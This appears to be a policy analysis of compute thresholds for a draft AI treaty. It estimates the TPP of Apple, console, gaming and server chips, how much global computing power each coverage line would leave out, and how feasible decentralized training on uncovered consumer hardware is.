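Apple makes it hard to calculate a TPP for its current chips. According to All About Circuits, Apple had not published an operations-per-second figure when the M5 came out. When Apple (2026) introduced the M5 Ultra and the M6 in August, it gave only relative speeds, such as "up to 4.5x" the M3 Ultra's peak AI performance.

*Apple 32-Core M5 Max vs Apple 40-Core M5 Max*, from an unofficial database, lists the larger M5 Max at 132.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,062 (132.7 × 8). The M5 Ultra joins two M5 Max chips, so its TPP should be about 2,123. Both figures are based on an assumed graphics processor speed of 1.62 gigahertz. In *Apple A19/M5 GPU Neural Accelerators*, a developer who had tested the same design in an iPhone estimated 1.75 gigahertz, which would raise the Ultra's TPP to about 2,290.

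The table uses the database's figures for Apple's M-series and manufacturers' specifications for most of the rest. Each TPP covers only the fastest part of the chip.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Maximum memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M6 | about 43 at 8 bits | about 345 | 32 | 170 |
| Apple M5 Max | 132.7 at 8 bits | 1,062 | 128 | 614 |
| Apple M5 Ultra | 265.4 at 8 bits | 2,123 | 512 | 1,200 |
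| Nvidia GB10 (DGX Spark) | 500 at 4 bits | 2,000 | 128 | 273 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 59.4 at 16 bits | 950 | 128 | 256 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 300 at 8 bits | 2,400 | 16 | 576 |
| Xbox Series X | 12.15 at 32 bits | 389 | 16 | 560 |
| Apple A17 Pro (iPhone 15 Pro) | 35, probably at 8 bits | 280 | 8 | about 51 |
| H100, for comparison | 990 at 16 bits | 15,840 | 80 | 3,350 |

The M6 figure is the speed of the M5's ten graphics cores plus the increase of nearly 30 percent that Apple announced. Nvidia advertises the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, at 1,000 trillion operations per second, but half of that comes from sparsity. The AMD chip's speed is 40 graphics units times 512 operations per cycle times 2.9 billion cycles per second. Apple gave the speed of the A17 Pro's Neural Engine without saying which number format it meant.

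The US formula adds up all the processing units on a chip, so an exporter would also have to count the AI unit. Apple advertised the M4's AI unit, the Neural Engine, at 38 trillion operations per second. *Your Mac has a hidden AI chip*, an article by the computer retailer Hoxton Macs, reports a measured speed of 19 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying speed by bit length gives the same score for both figures, since 38 × 8 and 19 × 16 both equal 304. The M5 Ultra has twice as many Neural Engine cores as the M4. If each core is about as fast, its Neural Engine adds roughly 600 points and brings the whole chip to about 2,700. AMD's AI unit adds 400 to the Ryzen's score. Every integrated chip in the table stays far below 4,800, the only US threshold for products that are not for data centers.

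### Low scores and large models

The M5 Ultra's graphics processor has 13 percent of the H100's TPP and 36 percent of its memory bandwidth, but the chip comes with more than six times as much memory. The PlayStation 5 Pro has a slightly higher TPP than the M5 Ultra but only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to run any of the largest open models. A threshold based on TPP would cover the console before it covered the M5 Ultra.

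Running a language model has two phases, and TPP is relevant mainly to the first. In the first phase, the chip reads the user's prompt and processes many tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. In the second, it writes the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth is the limit. *BaseRT* (Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann, 2026) measured both phases on an M5 Pro, which has half the graphics cores of an M5 Max. The M5's new matrix circuits made the first phase much faster but did not speed up the second.

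Speed also depends heavily on the model's design. On the M5 Pro, a model with 27 billion parameters read a long prompt at 497 tokens per second and wrote 18 tokens per second. A model with 35 billion parameters read 2,788 tokens per second and wrote 111. The larger model was faster because it is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Waschkowski and colleagues were testing their own company's software, but one rival program wrote text about as fast as theirs with both models.

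Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which suit a chip with a lot of fairly slow memory. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Compressed to 4 bits, it takes up about 400 gigabytes, so it would need at least six H100s. In March 2025, reviewers ran it on one Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra and 512 gigabytes of memory at 17 or 18 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The M5 Ultra has about 50 percent more bandwidth and should reach around 25. Models that use all their parameters for each token run much more slowly. The research group LMSYS got only 2.7 tokens per second from a DGX Spark running Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to 8 bits.

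Owners can also link several Macs. Since December 2025, Apple's software has let Macs read one another's memory directly over a Thunderbolt 5 cable. That month the engineer Jeff Geerling tested four linked Mac Studios, which together had 1.5 terabytes of memory and were worth about $40,000. They ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at about 28 tokens per second. With a smaller model that fits on one machine, four Macs were only about 1.6 times as fast as one. Thunderbolt 5 carries about 20 gigabytes per second counting both directions, while an H100's links carry 900.

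*Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) notes that recent studies describe Macs with shared memory as the practical way for consumers to run large open models. Price still limits who will buy them for this. Dent (2026), in *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, gives a price of $11,299 and thinks the extra performance over the M5 Max is worth it only for select buyers.

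These speeds are for one user at a time, and a Mac has much less spare computing power than a data-center server for answering many people at once. It is even less suited to training. At half its peak speed, a single M5 Ultra would take almost 50 years to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit on further training of existing models in MIRI's draft treaty. Shared memory therefore matters mainly for running models that others have trained.

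### What a memory threshold would cover

Under MIRI's current draft, a cluster would need 120 M5 Ultras to exceed the computing limit, but only three with the maximum memory to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. For the M5 Max, the numbers are 239 and 11. A film studio with three maximum-memory M5 Ultra Macs in one editing room could therefore have a covered cluster, which it would have to register and move to a declared facility.

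Whether it did would depend on the definition of an AI chip, and the draft's purpose test gives uneven results for these machines. Nvidia sells the DGX Spark as a personal AI supercomputer, so it almost certainly counts. AMD's Ryzen chip has the same amount of memory and nearly the same bandwidth, but manufacturers also put it in gaming handhelds and ordinary laptops. Apple (2026) calls the new Mac Studio "the ultimate desktop for on-device AI" and, in the same sentence, recommends it for demanding professional work.

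A memory threshold for single chips would cause more trouble. If it covered every chip with more memory than an H100, it would include the M5 Max, which Apple offers in its *MacBook Pro with PROLED XDR Display*, released in November 2026. Deciding which memory to count would also be hard. On a PC with a graphics card, inspectors can count only the card's memory, but an integrated chip's CPU and GPU share one pool. A video editor may have bought 128 gigabytes to hold footage, and the same memory can hold an AI model.

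Drafters could add a minimum bandwidth of, say, 500 gigabytes per second, which would exempt most PCs, the DGX Spark and the Ryzen but still cover the M5 Max and M5 Ultra. But AMD's recent server CPUs also exceed 500 gigabytes per second and support several terabytes of memory, because large databases need both. A rule that ignored processing speed would therefore cover ordinary servers in banks and hospitals. For single machines, that seems a large burden to impose just to limit slow, private use of models that people can already download.

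### Server CPUs that cross the AI thresholds

Some server CPUs have already crossed the US speed thresholds. CSET analyzed more than 900 AI chip products and found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1, an AI training chip that CSET groups with CPUs, may need a full license for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-center CPUs appeared to fall under the lighter control. BIS apparently didn't intend to cover CPUs, since it left them out of its list of the chip types it meant to restrict. It did, however, name them in a separate anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time.

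CPUs are reaching the thresholds because designers have added circuits that multiply matrices. A server usually passes AI work from its CPU to a separate accelerator, but moving the data takes time, and using a second processor makes the software harder to write. A CPU that does the work itself avoids both problems. According to CSET, the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Intel's Xeon CPUs for some AI applications, and Alibaba Cloud advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models.

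CPU makers rarely publish a figure in trillions of operations per second, so CSET multiplied the operations each core performs per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, for example, has 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. With all cores running at their boosted speed of 2.9 gigahertz, the chip performs 380 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of about 3,040, higher than the M5 Ultra's. At the base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is only about 1,990. Because the chip has roughly 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, it falls under the lighter control at the boosted speed but is not covered at the base speed. CSET reported that BIS had not said which clock speed to use, and a treaty's annex would have to specify one.

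CSET lists arguments for and against exempting CPUs. An exemption would give China more chips for running models and free its scarce AI chips for training. Without one, Chinese customers might switch to domestic designs, and China provided 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023. CSET also expected Intel and AMD to disable the matrix circuits in CPUs for the Chinese market. That would be a way around export controls, but under a ban it could solve the problem with little disruption, because most server work doesn't use those circuits. Without them, the Xeon in the example would have a TPP of about 380 and would run a bank's database as well as before.

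### Presuming that a chip is covered

CSET also found a weakness in how chip factories detected restricted designs. At the time, a factory had to investigate a customer if a design included HBM and had more than 50 billion transistors. CPUs rarely have HBM, so this test usually missed them. It would also have missed Apple's largest chips. The M3 Ultra has 184 billion transistors, more than twice as many as an H100, but no HBM.

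The foundry rule of January 2025 doesn't depend on HBM in this way. It presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, is restricted. A designer without approved status can show that a chip is below the transistor limit by having either the factory or an approved packaging company verify the count (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Small designers were the main users of these two routes. BIS had approved 24 packaging companies, six of them South Korean.

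In November 2026, BIS withdrew both transistor routes from designers that are located in China, Russia and other listed countries, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. It did the same for five countries it was adding to its license requirement, including Singapore and Malaysia. These designers now need US approval or authorization. According to 이, BIS wanted to stop Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into parts below the transistor limit and having Korean or Taiwanese factories make them.

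A treaty could start from the same presumption, treating every advanced logic chip as an AI chip until someone shows otherwise. It would then cover chips whose status was unclear, even if the annex to MIRI's draft were late or badly worded. Inspectors would also not have to argue about a Mac's primary purpose.

The American exemptions would need changes to suit a ban. An approved designer is a company that the US government trusts to describe its chips honestly, and Apple, AMD, Nvidia and Sony were all on the first list. A ban would have to cover Nvidia's H100 however honestly Nvidia described it, so a treaty would have to exempt products instead of companies. Its members might also struggle to agree on trusted designers, since China would be a founding member and BIS wrote the rule largely to keep Chinese designers out.

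A limit on transistor count is a better starting point. The A17 Pro has 19 billion transistors and the Xbox Series X has 15.3 billion, so most phone and console chips of that size would pass without further paperwork. Nvidia's V100, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, has 21 billion and would pass too. A treaty would also need to limit TPP to stop factories from making new chips like the V100. Large Apple chips and server CPUs would exceed the transistor limit and need individual exemptions.

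Such a list would be long. TSMC alone made nearly 12,000 different products in 2024, though many used older processes that the presumption would not cover. If the list were not ready when the treaty took effect, factories could not lawfully ship phone processors, so governments would be under pressure to approve products in bulk. Temporarily exempting every design already in production below a certain TPP would make this manageable and let inspectors focus on new designs. Companies would dislike having to show those designs to an international body before release.

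Inspectors would also need to score hardware on what it can do, not on what its maker currently allows. Apple doesn't support direct programming of the Neural Engine, but developers have found ways to do it, and *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports nearly identical results from training on it in the M1, M2 and M5. A manufacturer that disables circuits to qualify for an exemption should have to do so permanently. Intel first disabled a set of instructions in its 2021 desktop CPUs through software and later disabled them physically.

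Inspectors at the chip factory can't tell how much memory a product will have. Apple uses the same logic dies in an M5 Ultra with 256 gigabytes and one with 512, and the memory chips are added only after the dies leave the factory. If a treaty exempted the smaller version and required buyers to register the larger one, inspectors would have to track the dies to the companies that package and assemble them.

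## How much computing power does each possible line leave out?

Nobody has measured the uncovered remainder, which is the combined computing power of every processor that a coverage line leaves out. A rough estimate for all the world's processors at the end of 2026 is about 110 million H100-equivalents. Data-center accelerators account for a little under half of that, and their number can be estimated fairly well from company revenues and a few disclosures. The figures for everything else are mostly guesses, but the arithmetic is simple, so a reader can replace any guess with a better one.

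### The chips that somebody counts

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At full power these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming that a chip takes about three months to go into service.

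Growth rates published in the autumn of 2026 make it possible to extend that figure to the end of the year in two ways:

- Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold over a year. Multiplying 20 million by 2.6 gives 52 million.
- Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so at that rate they would sell about 33 million in 2026, for a total of 53 million.

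The two results are not independent, because both use the same sales data. Data center figures imply a higher total. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, while the growth rates suggest about 33 million for the same month. Some of the sites were still under construction, which may explain part of the gap. The estimate below uses 50 million for the end of 2026, with a range of 40 to 65 million.

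Nvidia's statements give some support to the underlying data. Its chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares these figures with its revenue-based estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch AI is less confident in its figures for other makers, especially Amazon.

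Epoch AI measures chips by their 8-bit speed, and TPP would give the newest ones more weight. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second but 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations. It counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed and 3.8 by TPP. Nvidia had sold 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so using TPP adds about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for that product alone. If a treaty used TPP, the true total would probably be above 50 million.

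### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI's database excludes gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other makers. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

The missing years add relatively little computing power. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in mid-2020 and sold about 226,000 of them in the second quarter of 2022. Even if it had sold that many in each of the six quarters before 2022, the total for those quarters would be 1.4 million chips, or about 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Earlier chips were slower, and the market for them was much smaller. Epoch AI found that older Nvidia generations tend to provide less than half of cumulative computing power around four years after their introduction.

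Leaving out minor data-center models also omits little computing power. Epoch AI rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia card from 2023, down to zero. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for that year. At about $8,000 per card, that would be around 300,000 cards with a combined capacity of less than 60,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model counts this revenue as H100 revenue, so the total hardly changes.

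Smaller chipmakers are harder to assess because there are so many of them. Jon Peddie Research's *Too many AI chips, too few customers* (2026) reports that the number of suppliers has risen 267 percent and investors have put in more than $31 billion, but customer demand has not kept up. This suggests that the omitted chipmakers have sold little so far. Altogether, the omitted data-center chips probably add about 1 million H100-equivalents.

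### Weak data-center chips

For each chip model, Epoch AI lists the number sold and their total capacity in H100-equivalents. Dividing capacity by the number of chips and multiplying by 15,840 gives the approximate TPP of each chip. In the first quarter of 2024, for example, Google received about 416,000 TPU v5e chips with a total capacity of 82,700 H100-equivalents, so each has a TPP of about 3,150. The method gives half the true score for chips that are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, such as AMD's MI250X, so those need a manual correction.

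By the end of September 2024, the database had about 9.2 million chips with a combined capacity of 5.0 million H100-equivalents. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 made up 40 percent of the units but only 13 percent of the capacity. They were mainly Google's TPU v5e, Nvidia's H20, and Amazon's Trainium1 and Inferentia. Google and Amazon together owned more than four-fifths of these weaker chips, so inspectors could have found most of them by visiting two companies.

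The weaker chips' share of capacity has fallen sharply since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. Among the counted data-center chips, those with a TPP below 4,800 now probably provide about 1 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents.

### The processors that nobody counts

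Estimates of the computing power in consumer hardware are rare. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates that GPUs worldwide could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. This figure includes data-center GPUs and probably the graphics processors inside Apple's devices. For each year, AI Impacts multiplied worldwide spending on GPUs by the computing power that a dollar bought, then removed the GPUs that had probably failed.

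Multiplying this capacity by the bit length of 32 and dividing by the H100's TPP gives about 8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3 to 16 million. The estimate could be too low, because many gaming cards have matrix circuits that are much faster at shorter formats. As a check, AI Impacts calculated that Google's training run for PaLM would have occupied about 0.01 percent of this capacity for 64 days, which seems plausible.

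The most important consumer devices for a coverage line are gaming cards with a TPP above 4,800. One way to guess how many exist is to use the monthly hardware survey of Steam, the largest online store for PC games. In 2024 and 2025, about 1 percent of surveyed machines had one of these cards, the RTX 4090. Steam's owner, Valve, reported 132 million monthly users for 2021, so 1 percent would be about 1.3 million cards. The survey misses cards in machines that don't run Steam, including cards people bought for AI.

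The second way starts from Nvidia's gaming revenue, which was about $31 billion in the three years to January 2025. If the RTX 4090 brought in a tenth of that at $1,300 per card, Nvidia sold about 2.4 million. Ten million cards at a TPP of 5,285 would equal 3.3 million H100-equivalents on paper (10,000,000 × 5,285 ÷ 15,840), but they would have brought in $13 billion, more than 40 percent of Nvidia's gaming revenue. That seems too high for one expensive model. With the RTX 5090 and the fastest workstation cards included, a reasonable guess is 4 million cards and 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

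The table applies the same conversion to the whole stock. The device counts and average TPP are guesses in every row except the first, so the results in those rows are no more reliable than the guesses.

| Part of the stock | Devices in use | Average TPP | Million H100-equivalents | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted data-center accelerators | about 33 million | – | 50 | 40–65 | Sales estimates, extended to the end of 2026 |
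| Other data-center accelerators | a few million | – | 1 | 0.5–2 | Guess from early sales |
| Gaming and workstation cards | 250 million | 950 | 15 | 9–25 | Guess |
| Macs | 120 million | 350 | 3 | 1–4 | Guess |
| Other PCs without a graphics card | 1 billion | 100 | 6 | 2–12 | Guess |
| Phones | 5 billion | 100 | 32 | 10–60 | Weak guess |
| Games consoles | 150 million | 300 | 3 | 2–4 | Guess |
| Server CPUs | 80 million | 400 | 2 | 1–4 | Guess |
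| Total | over 6 billion | – | 112 | about 65–175 | Mostly guesswork outside data centers |

The average for gaming cards is close to the scores of two very common models, the RTX 3060 (about 820) and the RTX 4060 (about 970). Phones cause most of the uncertainty. The iPhone 15 Pro's AI unit alone scores about 280, but most phones in use are older or cheaper. If the average phone scored 200 instead of 100, phones would have more computing power on paper than all the data-center accelerators. Without phones, the total would be about 80 million, and data-center accelerators would make up almost two-thirds of it.

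### Four possible lines

A treaty could set its threshold at either of the two main TPP levels in the US rules and apply it to data-center chips only or to all processors. In the next table, "data-center chips" means accelerators, so server CPUs count only under the two lines that cover all processors. None of the lines uses performance density. Capacity is in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Coverage line | Covered | Left out | Left out, ignoring phones | Devices covered | Owners |
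|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center chips, TPP of 4,800 or more | 49 | 63 | 31 | 27 million | Thousands |
| Data-center chips, TPP of 1,600 or more | 50.5 | 61.5 | 29.5 | 34 million | Tens of thousands |
| Any processor, TPP of 4,800 or more | 50.5 | 61.5 | 29.5 | 31 million | About 3 million |
| Any processor, TPP of 1,600 or more | 60 | 52 | 20 | 95 million | About 50 million |

The covered capacity in the first row is the most reliable figure because it depends mainly on Epoch AI's estimates. The number of chips is less certain because it is based on assumptions of about 15 million at the end of 2025 and another 12 million in 2026, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each. The numbers of owners are all guesses, and only their order of magnitude is informative.

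A few companies own most of the capacity in the first row. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world total. Customs records suggest that about 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China. MIRI's draft treaty would begin with those two countries, so it would start with about four-fifths of what the first line covers. Phones and gaming cards, by contrast, are spread across the world.

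Lowering the data-center threshold to 1,600 adds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Many of the added chips are Google's and Amazon's own, and the newly covered owners are mostly universities and companies with older or smaller Nvidia chips such as the V100. Dropping the data-center criterion but keeping the threshold at 4,800 adds about the same capacity, nearly all of it in RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s. (A few of the largest server CPUs may also exceed 4,800, depending on clock speed.) But this line brings in millions of people instead of tens of thousands of organizations. If negotiators want slightly more coverage than the first line gives, the lower data-center threshold is clearly the better choice.

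Either change is small compared with the uncertainty about how many covered chips inspectors might miss. Smugglers have taken chips into China, perhaps as many as 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and finding them could matter about as much as moving the line.

Only the lowest line, a TPP of 1,600, would cover much more computing power, and most of the increase comes from gaming cards. The estimate assumes that a fifth of all graphics cards, or 50 million, reach this line, including the RTX 3080, RTX 4070 and RTX 5070. At an average TPP of 2,500, they provide about 8 million H100-equivalents. The line would also cover perhaps 5 million PlayStation 5 Pro consoles and 5 million server CPUs, which together add less than 2 million. It would cover almost no Macs, since only the M5 Ultra clearly exceeds 1,600. Although this line would affect tens of millions of owners, it would still leave out nearly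 half of the world's theoretical computing power.

### Why something always remains

Weak processors are so numerous that their scores add up to a large total. If a treaty used the first line, inspectors would have to account for about one chip for every two H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent takes three RTX 4090s, or 158 phones at an average TPP of 100. Covering the 32 million H100-equivalents in phones would mean dealing with 5 billion phones, and the threshold would have to be so low that it included practically every modern electronic device with a screen.

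As the line falls, the number of owners also rises much faster than capacity. Between the first row and the last, covered capacity increases by 22 percent, while the number of owners goes from thousands to tens of millions. This is because data-center operators buy the fastest chips by the thousand, while a household usually has one graphics card or one console, so each step down reaches people who individually own less computing power.

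A third problem is the hardware that people bought, from shops or second-hand, before the rule. AI Impacts assumed that GPUs work for six years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half, but called these figures highly speculative. On that assumption, about 90 percent of the cards sold just before a ban would still work after four years, and 9 percent after eight. A ban on new sales would therefore need most of a decade for existing cards to fail, and it would not remove cards that owners kept unused in storage.

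These reasons apply to theoretical capacity, not to how much of the remainder anyone could gather and use for AI. Most of the phones would probably be useless for training.

### Could the covered share keep rising?

Data-center chips have grown from a small part of the world's computing power to a large one within four years. Epoch AI's database shows about 0.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2023, or 5 percent of the 8 million that AI Impacts' estimate implies for all GPUs and TPUs at the time. Including sales from before 2022 would raise that share somewhat. The share is now almost two-thirds, excluding phones, which AI Impacts' figure also seems to leave out.

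Nvidia's sales have also shifted toward data centers. Its revenue from data-center computing rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later, while its gaming revenue rose from about $9 billion to about $11 billion. If sales of AI chips keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will buy about 80 million H100-equivalents in 2027, more than all the computing power that now exists outside data-center accelerators. A line that covers only data-center chips would then cover a growing share of total computing power, even if the threshold stayed the same.

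Growth may not continue at this rate. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and their growth then slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A ban's effectiveness also depends on how much computing power the uncovered chips have in total, so a rising covered share is less reassuring than it sounds. Doubling the covered stock would raise that share but still leave 63 million H100-equivalents outside the first line.

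The trend might also reverse once a ban took effect. Companies would have less reason to buy new AI chips if they could no longer train larger models, while people would keep replacing their phones and graphics cards with faster ones. If the covered stock stopped growing at the end of 2026 and the computing power of everything else rose by 20 percent a year, the first line would cover only about a quarter of the world's computing power after five years. The rest would be two and a half times as large as today.

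## What could be done with the processors left out?

Most of the processors left out are in homes and offices, belong to millions of people and are connected only through the internet, so they are not equivalent to one large computer with the same total TPP. This makes it hard to train a large model from scratch on them, and less hard to train an existing model further. They can still run a model that fits on one card.

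### What limits each use

Training a language model from scratch takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than MIRI's draft treaty allows.

Scattered gaming cards could together do enough arithmetic for such a run, but their internet connections are too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. An H100 can send data to neighboring chips about 60,000 times as fast. In the simplest method, every machine holds a copy of the model and sends all its adjustments after each training step. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, each step would take eight days over home connections, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

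Further training of an existing model needs far fewer operations than training one from scratch. In reinforcement learning, a common form of further training, the machines spend most of their time generating trial answers, which a program then scores. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a card can generate answers, and the answers are small files, so slow links between machines matter much less.

Memory is the main limit on running a finished model. A card that can hold the whole model doesn't need to exchange data with other machines.

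### Training over the internet since 2024

Developers have two main ways to cope with slow links. They can let each participant train a separate copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results. In tests of DiLoCo, a 2023 method, participants trained alone for up to 500 steps, which cut traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Alternatively, developers can divide the model so that each card holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next card. Cards with little memory can then help train a large model.

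Both approaches work better with compression. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for about 70 seconds. Out of every 4,096 adjustments, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, which reduced the data from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146.

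The table compares four published runs. Total FLOP is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The last column shows how many times more computation a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would have used. The estimates assume that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and that the computation used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports.

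| Model | Date | Parameters (billions) | Hardware | Total FLOP | Frontier run, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2024 | 10 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 6 × 10²² | about 3,000 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 | Machines of approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | about 2,000 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 3,000 |
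| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | July 2026 | 8.6 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | about 100,000 |

Under MIRI's draft, all four would have needed approval, but none reached the prohibited level. Covenant-72B, the largest internet run in the table, came closest, at just under half of it. Its developers compare it with Llama 2 70B, a model almost three years older that Meta trained in an ordinary data center and released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, roughly matching Llama 2's 65.6 percent.

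The Covenant and INTELLECT-1 runs are weak evidence of what the processors left out could do, because they used H100s and B200s, which any plausible coverage line would include. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s by TPP, so each Covenant participant would have had a covered cluster under MIRI's draft. The runs do show that slow links are becoming less of an obstacle. INTELLECT-1's machines spent about 82 percent of their time computing and the rest exchanging results. Covenant's spent 94.5 percent computing, with a model seven times as large.

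The most relevant run is Pluralis-8B. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues report in *Agora* (2026) that it lasted 40 days and that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model was trained on 500 billion tokens at about 170,000 tokens per second, or 8.8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. About 18 H100s running at half their peak speed would match that speed. At this rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 3.6 years.

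The same paper gives an efficiency of 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of pooled capacity, so about 22 percent of the cards' theoretical capacity went into training, compared with about 34 percent for the researchers' baseline H100 setup. At the Pluralis efficiency, an RTX 4090 would contribute about 36 trillion useful operations per second, based on its speed with 32-bit totals. About 870 such cards could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if they ran day and night, or about 2,600 if their owners contributed eight hours a day. Those 2,600 cards are less than a thousandth of the roughly 4 million gaming and workstation cards with a TPP above 4,800.

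This estimate is probably optimistic. The researchers concluded from their tests that each participant needed a 200-megabit connection, over three times the typical home upload speed. Exchanges failed more often at 50 and 100 megabits. Pluralis also supplied some of the machines and ran the service that admitted new ones. Quality may also fall as more machines take part. According to Epoch AI, going from one DiLoCo participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a data center for the same result.

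Without compression, poor links can slow training greatly. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), researchers split long texts among eight A100s to train an 800-million-parameter model. Training was more than 20 times slower at 300 megabits per second than at 100 gigabits. Compression recovered nearly all the lost speed, but eight identical data-center chips are much easier to coordinate than hundreds of different home computers. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), an overview from October, still describes wide-area networks as slow and unreliable, and says firewalls and incompatible software make it harder for many institutions to pool their GPUs.

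### How far could it scale?

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough hardware for it this decade.

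It uses two earlier networks to estimate how much hardware volunteers and small investors might contribute. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network is worth about $30 billion, and spending the same amount on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

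The Folding@home comparison is more relevant to uncovered chips because volunteers used ordinary computers. Folding@home was fast enough to reach MIRI's prohibited level in five days. But each computer worked on its own piece of the problem, whereas machines training one model must keep exchanging results. The volunteers were also contributing to public medical research, and an openly illegal project would presumably attract far fewer people.

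The 20-fold growth rate is also a poor guide to home computers, because much of the recent growth came from data-center chips. Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters with volunteers in 2025 and one with 8.6 billion parameters in 2026. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an older volunteer run that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken more than three months on eight V100s. Home computers were therefore already useful for training several years ago, but only for small models.

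### Does this refute the claim about home computers?

Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that training very powerful models across a large number of home computers "is unlikely to ever be feasible". They meant powerful "relative to the state of the art at the time". Most published results don't test this claim, because they involve groups of data-center chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a run over several of their own sites from communities that train a model over the internet. Aarne and Petrie's claim concerns an extreme version of community training.

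Pluralis-8B shows that people can train a language model with billions of parameters mostly on consumer GPUs over internet connections. But the run used about 100,000 times less computation than a frontier model of mid-2026, so it does not contradict the claim about powerful models and, if anything, makes that claim look stronger.

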